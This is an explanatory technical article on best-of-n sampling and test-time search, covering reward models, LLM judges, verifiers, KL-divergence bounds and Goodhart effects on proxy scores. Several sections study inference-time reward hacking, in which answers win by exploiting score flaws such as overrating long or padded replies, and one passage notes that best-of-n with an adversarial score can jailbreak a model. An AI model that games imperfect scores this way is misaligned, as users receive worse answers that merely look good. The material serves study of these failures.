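# Best-of-n sampling and test-time search as optimization pressure on proxy scores

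## Choosing among sampled answers with an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model without further training. A program sends the same prompt to the model n times, scores each answer, and returns the one with the highest score. It is one of several test-time (or "inference-time") methods, which use extra computation when answering instead of during training. Most of these methods need an automatic way to tell good answers from bad ones, and any such scoring makes mistakes. How much the mistakes matter depends on how strongly the system selects for high scores, and researchers have measured this relation since about 2020.

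### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, and the model then computes new probabilities with that token included. Because of this randomness, two runs on the same prompt can reach different conclusions. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance. The *base distribution* for a prompt is the set of answers the model might give, each with its probability.

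The model that gives the best single answer may not be the best one to sample from, because choosing among answers works better when they vary. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI models on grade-school arithmetic problems. They measured how often a single answer at temperature zero was right, and how often at least one of 100 answers at temperature 0.7 was right. Single-answer accuracy more or less kept improving with more training. The 100-answer success rate peaked within the first few passes through the data and then fell, because the model had grown overconfident and its answers no longer covered enough different solutions.

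### Where the scores come from

A *reward model* learns its scores from people's comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already summarize, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it on about 64,000 such choices. This is still the usual recipe: Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the same pairwise form as canonical. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the training assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

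$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Reward model training uses the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, and adjusts the weights to minimize log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r is an answer's score. This penalty is about 0.13 when the answer people chose scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a one-point difference corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

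The larger of two reward models that Stiennon and colleagues tested matched labelers' choices on news summaries 66.5% of the time, while labelers matched one another 66.9% of the time, even though its training comparisons included no news summaries. Yet the models also made obvious errors. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller one usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end. The larger one scored a post's title printed twice above the title printed once in roughly four cases out of ten.

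A *judge* is a general language model with a prompt that asks it to grade or compare answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out the basic variants: the judge compares two answers, or grades one answer on its own, and in either case it may have a reference solution to consult. Comparing every pair gets expensive quickly (16 answers make 120 pairs), while grades for single answers may miss small differences. In their tests GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole operation as one formula,

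$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where x is the material under evaluation, C the surrounding instructions and criteria, ⊕ the act of joining them into one input, and 𝓔 whatever verdict the model then generates. The formula makes plain that the verdict depends on C as well as on x, and Gu and colleagues warn that small changes of wording can shift it. Judges now often score against a rubric, a list of separate criteria, both in benchmarks and as a training reward, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

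A *verifier* judges only whether an answer is correct. It can be an ordinary program, such as a test suite for code or a few lines that check whether a reply avoids the letter u, or it can be a learned model. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, marking each solution right or wrong by its final number alone, and training a second model to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They acknowledge that this method marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number by bad reasoning. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, either in addition to the final result or instead of it.

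### Proxy score, true quality and Goodhart's law

The *proxy score* is the number a system computes and uses to select an answer, whether it comes from a reward model, a judge or a verifier. The *true quality* of the answer is what that score is supposed to measure. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction and argue that every proxy is imperfect, partly because good human labels are scarce and partly because goals such as safety are hard to reduce to a single number. True quality is also hard to observe, so experimenters often use a stand-in called the gold reward. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

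Goodhart's law, an adage that began in economics, is usually given as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People trust a score because, among ordinary answers, high scores and high quality go together. But searching for high scores also turns up answers that score well for some other reason, and the harder one searches, the larger their share among the winners. Cobbe and colleagues ran into this early, when their verifier's picks began to get worse past 400 sampled solutions per problem.

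### The procedure, and a case where it fails

Best-of-n, which also goes by the names rejection sampling and reranking, takes four steps.

1. Fix a prompt and a number n.
2. Draw n answers independently from the base distribution.
3. Compute the proxy score of each answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest proxy score and discard the rest.

Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, n is 4, and the reward model scores long, neatly formatted replies too highly. The numbers below are invented.

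| Answer | Proxy score | True quality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| A. "About eight minutes." | 0.9 | 7 |
| B. Two sentences: 150 million km at 300,000 km per second, so 500 seconds, or 8 minutes 20 seconds | 1.9 | 9 |
| C. Four paragraphs with headings, concluding "about eight seconds" | 2.4 | 2 |
| D. "It depends on the season." | −0.6 | 1 |

Best-of-4 returns C, which is worse than a random pick, whose average quality would have been 4.75. The score still orders four of the six possible pairs correctly, since it puts D last and B above A. That is about the rate at which the labelers in the summarization study agreed with each other. But best-of-n returns only the top-scoring answer, so one error at the top decides the outcome. If the sampler had not produced C, the same score would have selected B, the best of the four answers.

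Real scores do better than this one, but they too can agree with reference labels on average and still select poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that a judge with a moderate overall correlation with the reference labels captured only 21.0% of the gain that perfect best-of-4 selection would have brought over a random pick. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark much like the table, in which a reward model usually has to find one correct answer among four, and guessing gets 25%. The strongest model averaged 84.1 over six domains but only 66.3 on prompts with a precise constraint to obey, where it picked a wrong answer about one time in three.

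*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. The loss in the example therefore comes entirely from outputs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The guarantee doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, where a perfectly accurate reward model can train a model less effectively than a less accurate one.

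### Early history

Sampling several texts and ranking them is older than the name best-of-n. Cobbe and colleagues credit Nichols and colleagues with a sample-and-rank method for collaborative storytelling in 2020. In the same year, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to test how well different scores remain good measures of quality when someone optimizes them. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post, kept the top one under each score, and had people rate the result. They thought the method inefficient but liked that it was simple and that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the selected answer the same. One of the scores was ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Optimizing it made quality peak sooner than optimizing the reward models did, and at a much lower level.

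Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They first trained it to imitate people who used the browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, and for best-of-n sampling with n set to 4, 16 or 64. Human raters preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the plain imitation model's answers 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learning version's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone.

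In a 2022 post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI noted that the best-of-64 model had outperformed the reinforcement-learning model and suggested that part of the reason was that it "got to browse many more websites". Each best-of-64 answer is chosen from 64 separate browsing sessions, so the comparison is confounded by a large difference in computation per question. Nakano and colleagues also suggested that the reward model had been trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit, and that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning that best-of-n does not. The result applies to GPT-3 and the reinforcement learning of 2021, and does not establish a general ranking of the two methods.

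### Why selection counts as optimization

Nakano and colleagues described best-of-n as an alternative way of optimizing against the reward model. The description is accurate even though best-of-n changes no weights, because users see only the winning answers. As n grows, the distribution of those answers shifts toward high proxy scores, much as a model's answers shift when reinforcement learning changes its weights. The size of the shift can be measured by KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model in KL divergence.

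If one answer in a hundred contains a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else, a user who gets a single sample sees the flaw 1% of the time. Best-of-n sampling selects a flawed answer whenever at least one appears among the n samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 15% for n = 16 and 47% for n = 64. Both values have been used in published work. *WebGPT* used n = 64 for its largest model, and in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) each of 20 reward models chose among 16 answers per prompt. The same formula applies to a rare excellent answer that the reward model scores highest, which is why the method is appealing.

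Unlike training, best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, so it can return only answers that the base model would sometimes have given anyway. It also has to generate and score n answers for every question, whereas training is done once.

### Four forms of test-time optimization

Best-of-n is the simplest way to select among finished answers. It uses the score only once, at the end, and the score's influence is easy to vary because it depends on a single number, n.

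Search over partial answers applies the score before an answer is finished. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues produced an estimate after every token, although they used it to rank whole solutions. With estimates for unfinished solutions, a search program can drop a low-scoring one and use its samples to continue a better-scoring one. The program then uses the score for many decisions within one answer, and a wrong early estimate can eliminate a solution that would have been correct.

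Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one, without using an external score. It works where answers are easy to match, such as numbers. Frequency is the proxy for correctness, so voting fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. Voting can also be combined with scoring. Cobbe and colleagues improved their results further by taking a vote among the solutions that their verifier ranked highest.

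With longer reasoning, the model explores within a single sample. It writes out intermediate work, may abandon one approach for another, and then gives its answer. No separate program compares candidates. If a proxy score is involved, it was applied during training, when a grader rewarded some final answers over others and so shaped which conclusions the model reaches when it reasons at length.

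## Measuring the selection pressure of best-of-n with KL divergence

The number n is a poor guide to how strongly best-of-n selects. With 64 samples, a reward model may have 64 different essays to choose from, but at most two different answers to a yes-or-no question. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, have no n. Researchers therefore usually compare methods by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of their output distributions from the base distribution.

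### Definition

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before any selection, and q(y) the probability that a user receives y afterwards. The KL divergence of q from p is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm is positive for answers that selection made more likely and negative for answers it made less likely. The sum weights each answer by how often users receive it after selection. If a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time and selection raises this to 50%, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln(2/3), or about 0.14 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. KL divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise.

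Suppose a program samples until an answer meets some condition, and a fraction w of the base model's answers meet it. Each acceptable answer becomes 1/w times as likely and the rest get probability zero, so the KL divergence is ln(1/w). One nat corresponds to keeping 37% of the answers, and ten nats to keeping about one in 22,000. OpenAI uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimization a method has applied.

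### Deriving the formula

The KL divergence for best-of-n is easy to calculate if we replace each answer with its percentile u, the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher. We assume for now that no two answers share a score and that every answer has negligible probability.

1. A single draw from the base model is equally likely to land at any percentile, so u has a constant density of 1 between 0 and 1.
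2. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ.
3. Differentiating uⁿ gives the density of the winner's percentile, n·uⁿ⁻¹.
4. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the median answer half as likely.
5. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor over the winners:

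$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u \, du$$

6. Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence depends only on n, not on the model, the prompt or the score, so a perfect score and a worthless one give the same value at the same n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate, n/(n+1) |
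|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

The win rate is the chance that the selected answer has a higher proxy score than one fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it never exceeds n/(n+1). The n answers given to best-of-n and the fresh answer all come from the same distribution, so without ties the fresh answer has a 1/(n+1) chance of scoring highest, and the selected answer wins the rest of the time. Ties only pull the win rate back towards one half.

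### Slow growth with n

The term (n−1)/n approaches 1 as n grows, so for large n the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1. Doubling n adds about 0.69 nats, and each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 takes almost sixteen times as many samples and adds 2.7 nats. OpenAI considers this the main limitation of best-of-n. Its reinforcement learning typically reached 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same KL divergence.

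This slow growth applies to a single choice among finished answers. Beirami and colleagues also analyze a blockwise version, which samples several continuations after each block of text and keeps the best before moving on. KL divergence adds up over these choices, so ten rounds of best-of-4 can move the output by up to 6.4 nats while generating no more text than four complete answers. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 1,600 complete answers to move it as far. Beirami and colleagues report that the blockwise method generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and KL with n ten times smaller. A low n therefore doesn't imply weak selection if the program selects many times within one answer.

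### The formula is an upper bound

For several years researchers used ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n and base distributions. OpenAI's 2022 post did state a condition, that the base distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single answer has positive probability. Strictly speaking, no language model meets this condition, because every answer it can write has positive probability. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, and they list the post and five papers that relied on the equality, including those by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues.

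Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability ½, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring answer only when all n draws produce it, so its probability falls to 1/2ⁿ. The true KL divergence is then ln 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x).

| n | True KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
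| 10 | 0.685 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.17 |

The better answer's probability can rise only from ½ to 1, a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After about ten samples, best-of-n already picks the better answer almost every time, although the formula keeps rising without limit. The win rate also levels off, at 75%, because half of the opponent's answers are the same good answer and count as ties.

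The derivation fails here because it treats percentiles as continuous. In the two-answer model, every percentile above 0.5 belongs to the same answer, so choosing the 99th percentile over the 60th gives the user the same answer. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses this observation to give a second proof of the bound, based on a general theorem that merging outcomes can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. The formula holds exactly when no two answers share a score and the scores have a continuous distribution without gaps.

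How much this matters depends on how often the samples repeat. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the true value by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and below 0.01 for n = 64, but for n = 1,000 the bound only guarantees an error below 2 nats. The error is usually small for long answers because each one is very unlikely. Even if the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to every token, a 100-token answer has a probability of about two in ten billion.

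Beirami and colleagues computed the divergence for prompts given to Gemma 9B, an open model from Google. For questions with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n around 20. They propose an estimate that also uses the base model's probability of the selected answer. It closely followed the exact value in their numerical tests, though it varies a good deal between runs when a rare answer turns up in some and not in others.

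In another of their examples, the model has five possible answers. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the KL divergence climbs to about 1.4 nats, where best-of-n almost always picks the best of the four common answers, and stays there until n nears 10,000. It then climbs to 9.2 nats as the rare answer takes over. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, more than twice the true value. If the rare answer exploits a flaw in the score, someone who stops testing at n = 100 may mistake the flat stretch for stability.

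The formula overstates the KL divergence, so published curves that plot win rate or average score against the formula's value make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues point out that the true curve is always at least as good.

### Exponential tilting and why best-of-n comes close to it

Suppose someone wants the highest possible average proxy score and will accept only a fixed KL divergence from the base model. The best solution is exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its score:

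$$q_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Here r(y) is the score, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ controls the strength. A smaller λ gives a stronger tilt and a larger KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this solution is unique. The reason fits on one line. For any distribution q,

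$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda)$$

The left side is the average score minus a penalty of λ per nat of KL divergence. The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is never positive, so the left side is largest when q equals the tilted distribution. This distribution solves the original problem when λ is chosen so that its KL divergence equals the allowed amount. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same optimum, although training may not reach it.

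Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at score percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which equals n·e^((n−1) ln u). So best-of-n is an exponential tilt that uses ln u in place of the raw score. It matches tilting by the raw score only when the score increases linearly with ln u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case of exact agreement for single-step outputs. In that case, the scores have a maximum, and the fraction of answers scoring below a given level shrinks exponentially as the level drops.

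Best-of-n comes much closer to the optimal tilt when the aim is a high win rate, because only the ranking counts. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that tilting by the percentile u gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Best-of-n tilts by ln u, which is almost equal to u − 1 near the top of the ranking. With large n the winner is nearly always near the top, so the two tilts almost coincide. Gui and colleagues find the largest difference in win rate at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, the ideal tilt wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. By n = 16 both win 94.1%.

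Best-of-n is efficient in KL divergence but not in computation. Beirami and colleagues compare it with sampling until an answer's score meets a threshold. A threshold that admits the top 16% of answers gives the same KL divergence as best-of-16. Its win rate is 92.0% instead of 94.1%, but it takes 6.3 samples on average instead of 16. They conclude that the threshold rule raises the score more for a given amount of computation.

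The case for best-of-n is less complete when the aim is a high average score. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the ideal tilt become equivalent as answers grow longer, but they assume that the model draws each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. Their theorem also needs n to grow exponentially with the length of the answer, and it shows only that the divergence per token between the two methods vanishes, so the total may not. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a limited stretch of preceding text, but they still assume that the score is a sum of local terms, which is not true of most reward models.

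The numerical evidence is more encouraging than the theorems. Yang and colleagues found that best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the ideal tilt for every n up to 1,000, using random base distributions and random scores over more than 1,000 possible answers. With fewer than ten possible answers, the gap was still below 0.5 nats.

Mroueh also bounds the gap between the two distributions for finite n, but the bound contains a factor that grows with the strength of the tilt. For budgets above about 0.8 nats, the bound is larger than the budget itself, so it does not show that the distributions are close at the values of n that people use.

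Under admittedly strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximation in which best-of-n acts like a tilt with λ close to σ/√(2 ln n), where σ is the spread of the scores. A smaller λ means a stronger tilt, so the strength grows with n, but even more slowly than the KL divergence does. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a bound for a softened best-of-n, which picks among the n samples at random with a preference for high scores. The divergence between the ideal tilt and this version is at most ln(1 + C/n), where C depends on the scores and the strength of the tilt, so the gap closes as n grows.

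Mroueh also proves that if the scores of the base model's answers have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92σ. With normally distributed scores, best-of-16 gains 1.77σ, so another method with the same KL divergence could gain at most 0.15σ more.

These results all concern the score used for selection. Gui and colleagues assume that this score measures quality correctly, and their experiments use an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth. If the score ranks answers correctly, users get almost the largest improvement possible for a given departure from the base model. But if it overrates long answers, the same theorems imply that best-of-n is a nearly optimal way of finding long answers. Beirami and colleagues acknowledge this in their impact statement,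 where they write that best-of-n with an adversarial score can effectively jailbreak a model, that is, get it to produce output its developers tried to prevent.

### Where KL divergence misleads

At the sizes that occur in practice, KL divergence from the base model is an unreliable guide to whether a model has kept its abilities. A model can lose abilities at a small divergence or keep them at a large one. Beirami and colleagues rely on the usual argument for keeping the divergence small, which is that a model close to its base version keeps its abilities. This argument has some force, since a divergence of zero means that nothing has changed.

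A large KL divergence can be harmless. Suppose the score is a checksum of the text, which changes unpredictably with any change in wording. Best-of-1,000 then produces a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, the same as with the best reward model, but the answers are on average no better or worse than a random sample. Similarly, if a model writes "8 minutes" 99% of the time and "eight minutes" 1% of the time, always returning "eight minutes" gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats without changing the meaning.

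A small KL divergence can be harmful if it is concentrated on dangerous answers. Raising the probability of a dangerous answer from 0.1% to 5% requires only 0.15 nats, less than best-of-2 uses. Best-of-2 cannot produce this increase, though, because the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. A fiftyfold increase needs n of at least 50. Training has no such limit, so a KL divergence of 0.15 nats is much less reassuring for a trained model than for best-of-n.

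Suppose a model stops after each sentence with probability 0.2, so its answers average five sentences. Lowering this probability to 0.1 doubles the average to ten. The total KL divergence from the original model is 0.37 nats, less than for best-of-3.

Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on dialogue and summarization with several preference-training methods. They measured each resulting model's win rate, estimated KL divergence from the base model and average answer length. Their own method imitates best-of-n. Some of the other methods matched its win rate only by nearly doubling the length of the answers, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change well.

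They offer two explanations. KL divergence may not track the changes people notice, or their estimate of it may be poor, because it is very hard to estimate for long texts from a limited sample. Their data do not distinguish between the two. Best-of-n avoids the estimation problem because its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n for any model.

How strong the selection pressure appears also depends on the measure. Mroueh derives similar bounds for several alternatives, including total variation, the largest change that selection can make to the probability of any event. For best-of-n it is at most 0.47 at n = 4, 0.78 at n = 16 and 0.92 at n = 64, and it can never exceed 1. This bound is therefore close to its maximum at 64 samples, whereas the KL divergence almost doubles between 64 and 1,000. Neither measure depends on whether the selected answers are good.

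### Plotting quality against KL divergence

For that reason experimenters plot quality against KL divergence instead of relying on KL divergence alone. OpenAI describes an economical way to do this for best-of-n. Instead of running best-of-n again and again for every n, one draws a single batch of N answers, ranks them by proxy score from worst (1) to best (N), and measures the true quality of each. The answer with rank k would win in every group of n that contains it and otherwise only lower-ranked answers, so its weight in the average is

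$$\frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The same batch serves for every n up to N, and the formula supplies the position on the horizontal axis.

The four invented answers about sunlight have true qualities of 2, 9, 7 and 1, in order from highest proxy score to lowest. For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The first answer is selected in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the fourth in none, so the estimated quality is (3·2 + 2·9 + 1·7)/6, or about 5.17.

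| n | KL divergence by the formula | Average proxy score | Estimated true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.15 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.98 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.28 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

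## Why true quality can rise and then fall as n grows

The usual argument that best-of-n eventually makes answers worse has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The proxy score contains errors.
2. Picking the highest score favours answers with positive errors, meaning answers that score higher than they deserve.
3. Errors grow among the rare answers with very high scores.
4. Therefore, beyond some n, further selection lowers true quality.

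Proxy scores contain errors, and selecting the highest-scoring sample favours positive errors. This alone does not make true quality fall as n grows. Whether it falls depends on how the errors behave near the top of the ranking, which varies from one score to another.

### The winner's curse

An answer's proxy score U = V + X is the sum of its true quality V and an error X. An answer can score highest out of n because it is good or because its error is high. So if the errors average zero over the base distribution, the winner's error is still positive on average and tends to grow with n. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and so pay too much.

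The winner's curse doesn't by itself make the selected answer worse than a random one. Suppose all answers are equally good and the score adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The winner of best-of-100 then scores, on average, 2.51 points above the mean. All of that gain is error, but the user still gets an answer as good as a single sample.

### Why ordinary noise does not cause a fall

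When quality does vary, part of the winner's high score is real. Gao and colleagues work out how much under the heading of *regressional Goodhart*, a name from a 2018 taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant for the loss that occurs when a proxy is quality plus noise. If quality and noise are independent and both normal, with averages of zero, the average quality of answers with score u is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

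When true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of the average gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. If both standard deviations are 1, the proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so best-of-100 raises the proxy score by an average of 2.51 × √2, or 3.55, and true quality by half of that.

| n | Average highest of n standard normal draws | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true quality |
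|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between score and quality widens without limit as n grows, but quality never falls. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of quality, best-of-100 improves quality by 0.79 standard deviations. Improvement slows because the average maximum of n standard normal draws stays below √(2 ln n) and approaches it for large n, a standard result used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Going from 100 samples to 10,000 adds only about half as much quality as the first 100 did.

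Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell at high proxy scores in their experiments. They likewise infer from their formula that either the noise in their reward models violated the assumptions or some other effect was at work.

### The condition for a fall

Let q(u) be the average true quality of the base model's answers at percentile u of the proxy score. Best-of-n gives the winner's percentile a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average quality is

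$$Q(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

A small increase in n moves probability from answers below the percentile e^(−1/n) to answers above it. That percentile is the 85th for n = 6, the 94th for n = 16 and the 98th for n = 64. If q(u) rises all the way to the top, every increase in n raises Q(n), so Q(n) can fall only if q(u) falls somewhere.

Premise 3 is therefore too weak. With normal noise, each extra point of score brings half a point of error, so errors grow among high-scoring answers. But quality falls only where an extra point of score brings more than one extra point of error.

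### Scores that mislead at the extreme

In *extremal Goodhart*, another category in the same taxonomy, the relation between proxy and quality seen in ordinary answers no longer holds at extreme scores. This can be expected from a reward model because its training comparisons consist mostly of typical answers, so its scores for unusual ones are extrapolations.

True quality can rise and then fall as n grows even if the score misranks only a small fraction of answers. Suppose the score ranks the lowest-scoring 95% of answers perfectly, with quality rising steadily from 0 to 0.95. Across the top 5%, quality falls steadily from 0.95 back to 0, perhaps because those answers got their high scores through a trick such as padding.

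| n | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.705 |
| 6 | 0.719 |
| 16 | 0.626 |
| 32 | 0.464 |
| 64 | 0.281 |

This score ranks the better of two random answers higher 95% of the time, which makes it far more accurate than any reward model described so far. Yet quality peaks at n = 6, and by n = 31 best-of-n is worse than a random pick. Khalaf and colleagues tested the same kind of flaw with real text. They sampled 60,000 answers to one prompt from the open model Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a reward model. They defined true quality as equal to the score, except in a top slice where it fell as the score rose. Under best-of-n, true quality rose and then fell as n grew.

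Differences in spread can have a similar effect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models the scores of right and wrong answers as two normal distributions. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero. Suppose right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A score of 2 multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 2.2, but a score of 5 cuts those odds to about an eighth of their original value.

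The turnover occurs at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. This is an estimate of scale, not the exact peak. In the example n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead of 1.5, it is about 3,000. A modest change in how erratically a score treats wrong answers can therefore decide whether the fall comes at a sample size that anyone would use.

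### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent noise can also make true quality fall if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example, where one extreme event can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

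In this example, good answers have a quality of 1, bad answers have a quality of 0, and each answer's score is its quality plus independent noise. The table gives the factor by which seeing a given score multiplies the odds that an answer is good. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, which puts it on the border between light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed.

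| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | over 10⁴⁰ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With normal noise, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. When the error is already large, each extra point of error is so unlikely that an answer with a very high score almost certainly owes part of it to being good. With Laplace noise, the evidence stops getting stronger, so quality levels off. With t-distributed noise, a score of 100 is almost certainly due to a rare, large error, which is about as likely for a bad answer as for a good one, so as n grows the winners become no better than random picks.

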